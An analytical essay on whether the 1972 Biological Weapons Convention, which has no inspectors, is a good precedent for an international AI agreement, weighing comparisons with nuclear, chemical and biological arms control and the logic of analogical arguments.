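# Biotechnology and the Biological Weapons Convention as a Precedent for Governing AI

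## Biological weapons, their treaty and proposals for an AI agency

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (the Convention), nearly all states have given up biological and toxin weapons. Because the treaty has no inspectors, it has become a point of comparison in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have proposed an international AI agency that would set rules for advanced AI, monitor compliance, or both. They usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. A rival view is that AI resembles biotechnology more than nuclear technology, so an AI agreement will probably end up like the Convention, with rules that no international body checks.

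### What the Convention forbids

A biological weapon spreads toxins or disease-causing organisms, such as bacteria or viruses. Toxins are poisons made by living things, or synthetic copies of those poisons. The weapon generally has two parts, the agent (the organism or toxin) and a means of delivering it, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs for states that have not joined the convention. The guide mentions uses beyond the battlefield, including assassination and the infection of livestock and crops to cause food shortages and economic loss.

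States first limited these weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Protocol left governments free to make and store them. Several governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use them first. The Convention went further and banned possession. States were able to negotiate it after Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones and President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts in August 1971, and the treaty entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

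The treaty binds 189 states, according to UNODA. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

In Article I, the treaty's central ban, parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventing disease). They also give up weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article bans agents according to their purpose, judged by type and quantity, rather than listing forbidden organisms. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

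A vaccine maker may keep a culture stock, a living supply of the bacterium its vaccine protects against. The stock is lawful because the firm needs that organism, in that amount, to make and test the vaccine. If the firm held far more than it could use for production and testing, and could offer no other peaceful reason for the surplus, the surplus would fall under the ban, even though the organism is the same. A visitor who saw only the containers could not tell the lawful stock from the unlawful one, and would need to know what the firm makes, how much of it, and for whom.

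The criterion applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers things that nobody could make in 1972, and the parties have never had to update a list. But it also blurs the line between defence and offence, since a laboratory that studies how to protect troops against a disease may do much the same work as one that studies how to spread it. Article I does not explicitly ban use, which the Geneva Protocol already covered. The parties settled that point in 1996 by reaffirming that use violates the Convention too, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

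### Duties, complaints and conferences

Under Article III, parties may not transfer the forbidden items to anyone, or help any state, group of states or international organisation to acquire them. Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. This obligation matters because the treaty binds governments, while much of the relevant work goes on in companies and universities. A private laboratory comes under the ban only through national law. UNODA notes that every party must pass its own measures because the Convention has no provisions that apply automatically. Each party chooses the form of those measures and, unlike parties to the chemical weapons treaty, does not have to name a national authority to run them.

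Article X can conflict with Article III. It commits parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and gives them a right to take part in that exchange. Parties are also to carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic development. When a government refuses an export licence for laboratory equipment, it can cite Article III, and the government that wanted the equipment can cite Article X. Exporting states insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might contribute to a weapon, while some importing states want a way to challenge refusals. This dispute is decades old and was still the hardest issue at the Geneva talks in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie.

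A party that suspects another of cheating has two routes. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, either directly or through international procedures, and since 1986 any party has been able to call for a formal consultative meeting. The suspicious state may not believe the explanations it receives through consultation. Article VI allows a party to lodge a complaint, with its evidence, with the United Nations Security Council. The Council may then investigate, and all parties undertake to cooperate if it does. But the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each hold a veto, so in practice any of them can block an investigation of itself or an ally. States have been reluctant to use Article VI, and only Russia has formally done so, in 2022.

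The parties do most of their collective business at Review Conferences. Article XII provides for only one, five years after the treaty's entry into force, but the parties have held nine since 1980, and the tenth is due in 2027. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes two kinds of result. The parties go through the treaty article by article and record "additional understandings", such as the 1996 statement on use, which interpret a provision or give guidance on carrying it out. Since 2002 they have also adopted decisions about their work over the next five years, such as what their meetings between conferences will discuss.

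Additional understandings matter more than they might in another treaty because the convention is hard to change effectively by formal amendment. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of parties accept it, but it binds only those that have accepted it. If a majority accepted an amendment adding inspections, a state that opposed them could remain a party without being subject to them.

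The parties struggle to agree on a common text because they seek consensus, which a few determined delegations can block. In 2001 they disagreed so badly that they suspended the Fifth Review Conference for almost a year. Deadlock also does more damage than under most arms control agreements. Revill and colleagues observe that the parties have to make certain decisions just to keep existing arrangements in place. For example, the small unit in Geneva that supports the treaty would cease to exist if the parties failed to renew its mandate. The conferences have also not fully met Article XII's requirement to take account of new science and technology. Revill and colleagues judge that the parties have never carried out a systematic, in-depth review of these developments.

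The Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention, whose seven topics include compliance and verification. The group also operates by consensus. CBW Events reports that by the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, at least informally, but any party may go back on the agreed paragraphs if the whole document fails. The group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026.

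### Verification, and two agencies that do it

Verification means collecting and judging evidence, under agreed rules, on whether a state is keeping a treaty. Intelligence services also gather such evidence, but the accused state has not agreed to their methods and can dismiss their findings as hostile. The Convention has no international verification regime and no organisation of its own, according to UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). Negotiators tried to add binding measures in a protocol but failed in 2001. As confidence-building measures, parties exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and related matters, but no international inspectorate checks the reports.

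The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not use nuclear technology for weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in a comparison of five security arrangements that might hold lessons for AI. Inspectors visit facilities and report to a 35-member Board of Governors, with 13 members from countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two-year terms. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the Security Council. In Iran's case, an Iranian opposition group first exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors then went in and found violations, the agency reported Iran to the Council, and sanctions followed. The inspectors had turned an accusation by the government's enemies into a finding that other states could act on.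 In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from the sanctions. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the inspectors' reports showed that Iran was at first still keeping to it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the equivalent body for chemical weapons. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, and its founders modelled it on the IAEA. Its inspectors carry out routine visits and oversee the destruction of old stockpiles and the plants that made them. When one member accuses another, the OPCW can send a fact-finding mission or conduct a challenge inspection. Members elect a 41-seat Executive Council to supervise the work. Syria violated the treaty by using chemical weapons and failing to cooperate with inspectors, and the other members suspended some of its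 treaty rights.

The OPCW is the more instructive of the two for comparing biology with AI, because its treaty also rests on a general purpose criterion. Many chemicals are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and military uses, and the chemical treaty forbids them according to purpose, as the Convention does with biological agents. States still agreed to inspections. A ban based on purpose may be harder to verify than a ban on an object, but the definition alone cannot explain why the Convention has no inspectors.

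An inspectorate can also do less than people sometimes expect. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions or order a reactor shut. As Wasil and colleagues stress, it provides information, and the Security Council and individual governments decide what to do with it. Inspectors therefore give governments better evidence, but the veto that weakens Article VI remains an obstacle.

### AI models and the agencies proposed for them

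A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers, often many billions of them, called the model weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software repeatedly gives the model examples, such as passages of text, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights fit in a file, and someone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

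In AI, "compute" means the computing hardware and operations used to train or run a model. Training the largest models uses large numbers of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Producing a single answer from a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

Proposals for an AI agency differ widely in what the agency would do. The most modest would have it give scientific advice, assembling evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry so that governments could argue about policy from the same facts. It could do much of this with published research and whatever companies chose to share, and would need no right to enter anyone's premises. Many countries have already set up national AI safety institutes to measure risks and share research, and the agency could build on their work.

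Other proposals would have the agency set standards, for instance on the tests a developer must run before releasing a powerful model, which national regulators could apply. In one version that Wasil and colleagues describe, the agency would certify the regulators. This would leave the daily work to national law, as Article IV of the Convention does, but would add an outside body, which the Convention lacks, to judge whether the national system was good enough.

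The most demanding proposals would have the agency inspect states and companies to check that they keep to the standards, and look for unauthorised advanced AI development. The agency would need some access to data centres, records of chip use, or the developers themselves, and states would have to grant that access in advance. Comparisons with the IAEA and the OPCW mainly concern proposals of this kind. Even more ambitious schemes would have governments move certain kinds of advanced AI development into a joint international project, while more modest ones would have an agency help distribute the benefits of AI or prepare for emergencies. An agency could also combine these functions, and it might start with advice and acquire stronger powers later if its members allowed it.

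Wasil and colleagues credit the IAEA and the OPCW with robust powers to inspect and monitor, argue that the lack of verification has undermined the Convention, and conclude that effective verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any international agreement on AI. Even if they are right, states may not consent to verification. The parties to the Convention have not agreed to it in more than fifty years.

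## The argument from biotechnology and how an analogy can support it

The Convention's long life without inspectors is the basis of a prediction about AI. The argument from biotechnology has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI resembles biotechnology more than nuclear technology in the features that matter for control.
2. Those features largely determine whether inspectors can check a ban.
3. Those features are the reason the Convention has no inspectors.

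Conclusion: an AI agreement will probably lack verification too.

The shared features are that both technologies rest largely on knowledge, are widespread, mostly in private hands and dual-use. Premise 1 compares the technologies, premise 2 makes a general claim about arms control, and premise 3 explains a single historical outcome, so different evidence could disprove each one. For example, if governments left inspectors out of the Convention mainly because they thought biological weapons had little military value, premise 3 would be false even if AI closely resembled biotechnology.

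### Writers who defend or dispute parts of it

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue for most of premise 1. Nuclear technology has a fairly hard line between peaceful and military work, because a power station does not need uranium enriched to bomb grade. They see no such line in AI. They also stress that many firms and countries develop AI, and that little can stop a model spreading once its developer has released it openly. They name the Convention as a possible template for governing AI even though it has no inspection agency, and suggest sorting laboratories into tiers of concern and having different agencies authorise laboratories and shut them down. But they concede one likeness to nuclear technology that matters a great deal for inspection, which is that both technologies need scarce physical inputs (advanced chips, in the case of AI).

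AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) is more critical of the nuclear comparison. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. It says chips are harder to withhold because smugglers already evade export controls and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make the best ones. These arguments count against the nuclear model without supporting the biological one, and the commentary recommends other models, such as the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications.

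The right comparison may also depend on the kind of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the nuclear model may suit dangerous AI that requires substantial resources and has physical assets that can be monitored, while the model used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous but accessible. If so, premise 1 could hold for a small open-weight model but not for the largest training runs.

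Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, disputes premise 1 more directly and expects verifying an AI treaty to be difficult in much the same ways as verifying nuclear arms control. In both cases, inspectors have to cover companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information and account for a whole country's stock of dual-use items. However, Baker thought states were less willing to accept costly verification for AI because they gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023, but added that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

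The biological comparison can also support a much more optimistic conclusion. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, presents the Convention as a success. In this account, rival superpowers agreed that biological weapons were in nobody's interest, and biology flourished under strict rules. Javorsky does not mention that the Convention has no inspectors. The article also credits the treaty with strict rules that it probably did not cause. National regulators and professional ethics govern drug trials and laboratory safety, and would presumably do so without a ban on weapons.

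### When an analogy supports a prediction

Hopeful and gloomy analogies have to pass the same test. The features the two cases share must cause the outcome in the known case, and no difference between the cases may stop them from causing it in the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two versions of this test. The philosopher Mary Hesse's version, from 1966, requires a causal link between the shared features and the predicted one, and no known difference in anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha's version, from 2010, also allows other connections, such as a mathematical proof, but still rules out any "critical disanalogy", meaning a difference in something the connection depends on.

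Counting similarities does not show whether an analogy supports a conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives the example of two relations with the same logical structure, "has the same colour as" among swans and "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that lines of the same length do.

Counting differences is also a poor way to judge an analogy, because some differences strengthen its conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold hinders life. Similarly, if AI is harder to inspect than biology, that difference strengthens the prediction that an AI agreement will lack verification.

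The Convention supports at least one firm prediction, that an AI treaty will need national laws to back it. Article IV requires national measures because a treaty binds only governments, while much of the work happens outside them. The same would be true of AI, where private developers dominate the field. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. The prediction might not hold if, for instance, governments moved all advanced AI into a joint project that the treaty itself governed.

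It would be a bad inference, though from facts that look just as relevant, to conclude that an AI treaty will have no inspectors because AI and biology are both dual-use and the biology treaty has none. Chemistry and nuclear technology are also dual-use, and both have inspectors, so dual use alone cannot explain why the biology treaty lacks them. Repairing the inference would require finding something that biology shares with AI but not with chemistry, and showing that it explains the lack of inspectors.

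Premise 2 is meant to supply the missing connection. Philosophers call a premise of this type a determination rule, and one of their examples is the value of a used car. If that value depends only on make, year, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that agree on all of these have the same value, and a buyer who knows one value knows the other. In general form the rule is

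Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ),

where the outcome Q is a function F of the features P₁ to Pₘ. In the argument from biotechnology, Q is whether inspectors can check a ban, and the P's are the four shared features. If the rule held exactly, and AI matched biotechnology on all four, Q would have to be the same for both.

But the word "largely" in premise 2 leaves room for a variable that the rule omits. If Q also depends on whether a technology needs a scarce physical input, AI and biology may differ in that respect, so the answer for one might not settle the answer for the other. The conclusion also does not follow directly from Q, because Q is about whether inspectors *can* check a ban and the conclusion is about whether states *will* let them. This hardly matters if inspection is impossible, but if it is only difficult, the outcome also depends on what governments are willing to pay and reveal, which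 Baker thinks could change.

A long record of similar cases could support an analogy even when the cause is unknown. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. Franklin knew of no causal link, but the correlation was strong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Arms control has no comparable record, because the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes are too few to establish a pattern. The argument from biotechnology therefore depends heavily on identifying the cause correctly.

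Uncertainty about the premises also accumulates. Someone who gave each of the three an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all three hold at about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a premise failed, the conclusion might still be true, since states can refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to biology, but the precedent would not be a good reason to expect it. An analogy needs less support to make an idea worth taking seriously than to make it probable, and negotiators could reasonably plan for an AI agreement without inspectors on the strength of the Convention alone.

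### Analogies that do not predict anything

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) seems at first to contradict this test. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, the rival comparison, and concludes that such an analogy can be valuable even if the two domains are not closely similar.

Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA". Hatz then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and found further works through reference lists. The review included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. It excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or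 argued only for extending existing law to particular AI applications.

The 43 works cover four problem areas: the early development and control of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within countries. Verification is a dominant theme in the work on institutions and agreements, and many authors there doubt that inspectors could track fast-changing software the way they track nuclear material.

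Across these areas, Hatz found several uses of the analogy that do not depend on close likeness. Nuclear strategy provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing competition over AI. Its failures can also serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and an AI proposal that locked in one country's lead might be rejected for the same reason. Because governments seriously discussed the Baruch Plan, it is also easier to propose something equally bold for AI.

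In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch distinguishes predictive from conceptual analogical reasoning. Most of these uses are conceptual, as when a strategist borrows the idea of deterrence without claiming that rivalry over AI will unfold as the Cold War did. Warnings are closer to prediction, and they have to pass the causal test. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning only if fear of American dominance helped to defeat it and an AI plan could arouse a similar fear.

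The argument from biotechnology is predictive throughout, so Hatz's finding gives it little support. Hatz's selection rules probably also favoured works that found something to learn, since they would have excluded a critic who dismissed the comparison without studying a nuclear case. The Convention could still be useful if the prediction fails. For instance, a drafter might borrow its general purpose criterion for an AI treaty but also provide for inspectors, which the Convention lacks.

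Analogies can also persuade people without giving them evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health policies. According to the survey, proposals modelled on the IAEA often implicitly compare AI to nuclear technology, which affects whether people think a new organisation is necessary or feasible. Proposals modelled on the Convention could have the same effect, and might lead governments to give up on inspecting AI before anyone had worked out whether it was possible.

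### Manheim's objection

In the online essay *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim finds the differences between the two fields much more compelling than the similarities. Biorisk here covers natural disease, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Manheim begins with the attack surface, a computer security term for everything an attacker can target. Pathogens attack their hosts' bodies, which change little and which scientists understand increasingly well. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, politics and the economy as well as through human bodies.

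Manheim also finds a difference in mitigation. Countries have long-established, well-funded systems against infectious disease, as well as a treaty against biological weapons, whereas Manheim estimated that at most a few thousand people were working on managing AI risk, with perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. The last difference is that health services and laboratories have standards for what to report, to whom, and how to handle dangerous organisms. When Manheim wrote, it was unclear which AI incidents people should report, and no body existed to receive the reports.

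Some commenters disputed the biology. One pointed out that pathogens can attack agriculture and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood. A commenter identified only as Steve objected more fundamentally that Manheim seemed to be adding up similarities and subtracting differences to get an overall score. Steve asked whether the similarities between Manheim and himself were more compelling than the differences. The question can't be answered without a topic, because the two men are extremely similar in a conversation about anatomy but may not be in one about films. A difference matters only when it undermines a particular inference drawn from the similarity.

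Manheim replied that people do draw careless and misleading comparisons between AI and biology. Manheim accepted specific comparisons, such as that countries will pursue AI, like biological weapons, because it seems powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control, but opposed the general claim that AI needs the kind of regulation that pathogens get. Steve is right about the logic, though Manheim may well be right about how people talk. They also disagree less than the exchange suggests, because the essay itself concludes that the differences between the two fields alone are not enough to reject similar approaches to them.

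Under Steve's rule, the attack surface has little to do with verification. Inspectors go where people make or keep a weapon, and the range of possible targets does not change what they can see there. The attack surface might still matter indirectly, because states that feared many kinds of harm from AI could want an agreement verified more than they did with the Convention.

Mitigation also matters mainly because it affects how much states want inspection. Vaccines and disease surveillance limit the damage from an undetected violation, which makes a treaty without inspectors easier to accept. Governments with weaker defences against AI would have more reason to insist on inspection, though weak defences would not make a hidden project easier to find. The absence of an international ban on dangerous AI matters only because inspectors need a rule to check against, and an AI agreement would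 supply one.

Standards help verification because inspectors compare what they find with what a site has declared and recorded, and settled rules on record-keeping give them more to compare. In this respect AI is harder to inspect than biology, which strengthens the argument from biotechnology. However, governments could remove this difference by passing reporting rules, and good standards are evidently not enough to bring about inspections, since biology has had such standards for decades. Training the largest AI models also takes great numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to track. This difference from biology could do the most to defeat the argument, but Manheim does not discuss it.

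## Knowledge-based, widespread, private and dual-use: the four shared properties

Premise 1 is that AI resembles biotechnology, and differs from nuclear technology, in four properties. The comparison should also include chemistry, because states accepted inspectors for it even though it is a common civilian technology. Each property also needs a measure, since almost every technology depends on knowledge and has some military use.

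### Knowledge and scarce materials

A technology is knowledge-based if skilled people with full instructions could build the dangerous version without any physical item that others can withhold. Nuclear weapons depend on a great deal of knowledge, but they don't qualify because they also require fissionable material. In 1946 the United States put this material and the related technical information under a government commission, and banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, whose spies had penetrated the wartime American project, tested a bomb in 1949. Vermeer adds that a leak of nuclear secrets is irreversible, and that determined researchers can reach the same result without a leak.

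Governments therefore concentrated on what they could track, mainly fissionable material, weapons tests and delivery systems. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have ever acquired them, though dozens could. Controls on material can't be the only reason, because some countries that could build nuclear weapons evidently chose not to.

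Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium. A chemical arsenal requires large amounts of raw material, but much of it is ordinary industrial stock with many suppliers. Biological work requires laboratories and living material, and Vermeer includes genetic engineering among the technologies with physical assets that governments can control. That judgement fits civilian genetic engineering, where researchers work under strict laws and mostly want to obey them, but it applies much less to a secret weapons laboratory.

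AI is harder to control than biology in some ways and easier in others. A finished model is a file, and copying it takes none of the practical skill that laboratory work demands. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, conclude that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain because it is so intangible, especially as open-source AI spreads. But they acknowledge that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) depends on specialised chips that very few companies can make, which makes this stage of AI closer to nuclear technology than biology is. Premise 1 is therefore right about the knowledge behind models that anyone can download, but doubtful about the training of the most powerful ones.

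### Countries, firms and sites

For inspectors, the number of places that could do what a treaty forbids matters more than the number of people who use the technology. The nuclear industry is small enough that its sites can be counted. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2025 it worked in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 tamper-evident seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Such totals cover only the sites that inspectors know about, so before 2002 they would have left out Iran's secret ones.

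Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have declared thousands of civilian plants. Biology has no comparable figure, because the Biological Weapons Convention does not oblige governments to declare every relevant laboratory. A full list would have to include hospitals, universities, vaccine makers and farming companies in nearly every country. Vermeer rates the barriers to entry in genetic engineering as low.

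Using a chatbot brings a person no closer to training a frontier model than getting a vaccine brings a patient to making one, so counting users makes AI development look more widespread than it is. OpenAI's ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, according to Klyman and Piliero, and more than a billion people now use AI. But three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, currently offer the strongest public models. Klyman and Piliero stress that AI development spans tens of firms and countries, but they also report that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary compute. An agency that monitored only frontier training would oversee far fewer organisations than the IAEA oversees facilities, even if each organisation ran several data centres.

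But its workload would probably grow. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are now some months behind the leaders. More efficient algorithms can also improve a model's performance without better chips, as AI Frontiers points out. A treaty that restricted every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore cover more developers each year, and might start out resembling a nuclear agreement but come to resemble a biological one.

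### Private firms and state programmes

Private ownership makes inspection harder because a government can order its own sites opened but usually needs a law to open a company's, and companies worry about their trade secrets. Private leadership is clearest in AI, judging by Klyman and Piliero's count of notable models, although that count weights small and huge models equally. Private actors also lead genetic engineering, according to Vermeer, and in both fields they look to national and international bodies for guiding principles. Nuclear technology began as a state monopoly, but private companies now own many nuclear power stations, notably in the United States.

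The chemical industry shows that private ownership does not rule out inspection. Commercial firms run most of it, and the OPCW inspects their plants. Trade secrets make these inspections more expensive and more contentious, but states and companies agreed on terms.

"Private" is also a poor description of biological weapons, though not of biology. The best-known violation of the Convention was a secret Soviet state programme that defectors revealed, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Inspectors would have needed access to state institutes rather than private companies.

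The two fields also differ in what private firms want. Few companies have a commercial reason to make a biological weapon, but AI developers compete to build more capable models, which may be what a treaty would limit. An AI agency would therefore have to treat firms as possible violators in their own right. The Convention never had inspectors, but they would have worried mainly about governments. Premise 1 is true of ownership, but the two fields are less alike than it suggests.

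### Civilian and military uses

All four technologies are dual-use, so a more informative measure is whether any stage of the work is used only for weapons. Nuclear power is a substantial civilian industry. The United Nations' *Atomic Energy* web page counts 417 power reactors in more than 30 countries, with 62 more under construction. Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons and one, South Africa, gave them up, so more than twenty countries run reactors without having the bomb. AI Frontiers plays down this civilian side, noting that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, but civilian use is the reason the IAEA has to send inspectors into power stations.

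Klyman and Piliero distinguish peaceful from military nuclear work slightly too sharply. Some countries extract plutonium from spent fuel to fuel civilian reactors, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations could enrich it further for weapons. But inspectors can measure the level of enrichment.

The chemical treaty partly draws such a line. It supplements its purpose-based ban with lists of the chemicals that cause most concern, so inspectors know where to look first. The Convention has no such lists, and defensive and offensive research can look alike. AI has the same difficulty. In one of Klyman and Piliero's examples, a system that writes mass emails for a business could just as easily write disinformation. Premise 1 is strongest here, because AI and biology resemble each other in this respect more than either resembles nuclear technology.

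The four technologies compare as follows:

| Property | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI | Is AI closer to biology than to nuclear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | No: weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Partly: weapons need bulk materials, many of them ordinary | Largely: work needs laboratories and living material, but nothing as scarce as bomb fuel | Yes for a finished model; no for frontier training, which needs advanced chips | Yes for downloadable models; doubtful for frontier training |
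| Widespread | Over 1,300 facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards; power reactors in more than 30 countries | Thousands of declared plants | No full count; laboratories in nearly every country | More than a billion users and tens of developers, but three companies with the strongest public models | Yes for use; no for frontier training |
| Private | State monopoly at first, now mixed | Mostly private | Civilian work mostly private; Soviet weapons programme run by the state | 51 notable models from firms and two from governments in 2023 | Yes, but so is chemistry |
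| Dual-use | Yes, with a measurable line at enrichment | Yes, with lists to guide inspectors | Yes, with no clear line | Yes, with no clear line | Yes |
| International inspectors | Yes | Yes | No | None so far | Not applicable |

Chemistry fits the argument from biotechnology poorly. It is widespread, mostly private and dual-use, and it depends on no single scarce ingredient, yet it has inspectors. The four properties distinguish nuclear technology from the other three much better than they distinguish technologies with inspectors from those without.

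### What other writers take from the comparison

Javorsky calls biological weapons "uncontrollable, yet highly accessible". Javorsky chose biology over nuclear technology as a precedent for AI partly because people first encountered nuclear technology as a bomb. Accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima then ruined the reputation of nuclear power, which Javorsky says is more than 600 times safer than oil. The lesson for AI is to regulate early, before a disaster provokes an overreaction.

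Javorsky sees accessibility as a reason for hope, but in the argument from biotechnology it is a problem, because it gives inspectors too many places to look. The two views are compatible, because if many countries could acquire a weapon, none could count on staying ahead with it, and all might welcome a ban that they had no good way to verify.

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 Harvard report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, considers biotechnology alongside nuclear, aerospace and cyber technology. According to Hatz, it evaluates how the American government managed each of them, with goals such as preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and reducing catastrophic risks. It also examines how governments handle commercial interests. The report treats biotechnology as one of several sources of lessons for national policy, without implying that AI resembles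 it more than the others. Its best-known conclusion compares AI with nuclear technology. Simonite (2017) reports in *Wired* that Allen and Chan thought technologies such as autonomous robots could affect war and international relations as much as nuclear weapons have.

Vermeer's study covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how each is governed. The study supports premise 1 less than its inclusion of genetic engineering suggests. Vermeer deliberately leaves out biological weapons, reasoning that an international prohibition puts them in a separate category. Vermeer also classes genetic engineering as *not* dual-use, but notes that this describes policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference.

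At that conference, in California, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials discussed experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists had voluntarily paused some of this work until they understood the risks better, and the participants agreed that it could resume under restrictions. Vermeer attributes the success of the pause to a small community that agreed on the risks. AI researchers have no such consensus, and Vermeer notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call for a pause on powerful models, the pause Javorsky was defending. Vermeer would borrow from genetic engineering the use of trusted bodies that help researchers agree on rules.

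Encryption may match AI on the four properties better than genetic engineering does. Encryption software is intangible, has spread throughout commerce and protects both banks and armies. The United States treated it as a munition and restricted exports of the strong versions. Determined users abroad could get it anyway, American software companies lost sales, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report from the National Academies in 1996. This precedent is even more discouraging than the Convention, but it concerns one country's export rules, which its own companies opposed, and Vermeer thinks the security risks were probably smaller than the ones people now discuss for AI. Encryption shows that someone looking for a precedent with the four properties would not necessarily choose biotechnology, but it does not predict the fate of an AI treaty.

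Critics of the nuclear model do not turn to the Convention either. Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear inspection works because the materials are indispensable and leave measurable traces, so a routine visit can expose secret activity. AI has no such material, so they conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for it. The alternatives they suggest from biology are the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and feed, and attempts to regulate human gene editing. A drug company submits its product to a regulator because it wants permission to sell it, whereas a state with a forbidden project has strong reason to avoid scrutiny. Product regulation could still make commercial AI safer, but it is a poor guide to whether one state can check on another.

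AI Frontiers also recommends the Food and Drug Administration and the law of the sea as models. It argues that AI is not a weapon at all, an objection that applies equally to comparisons with biological and nuclear weapons. The point in either critique that comes closest to supporting premise 1 is that AI has no input like plutonium. Biology has none either, but neither does chemistry, so this doesn't favour biotechnology in particular.

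### General use and military value

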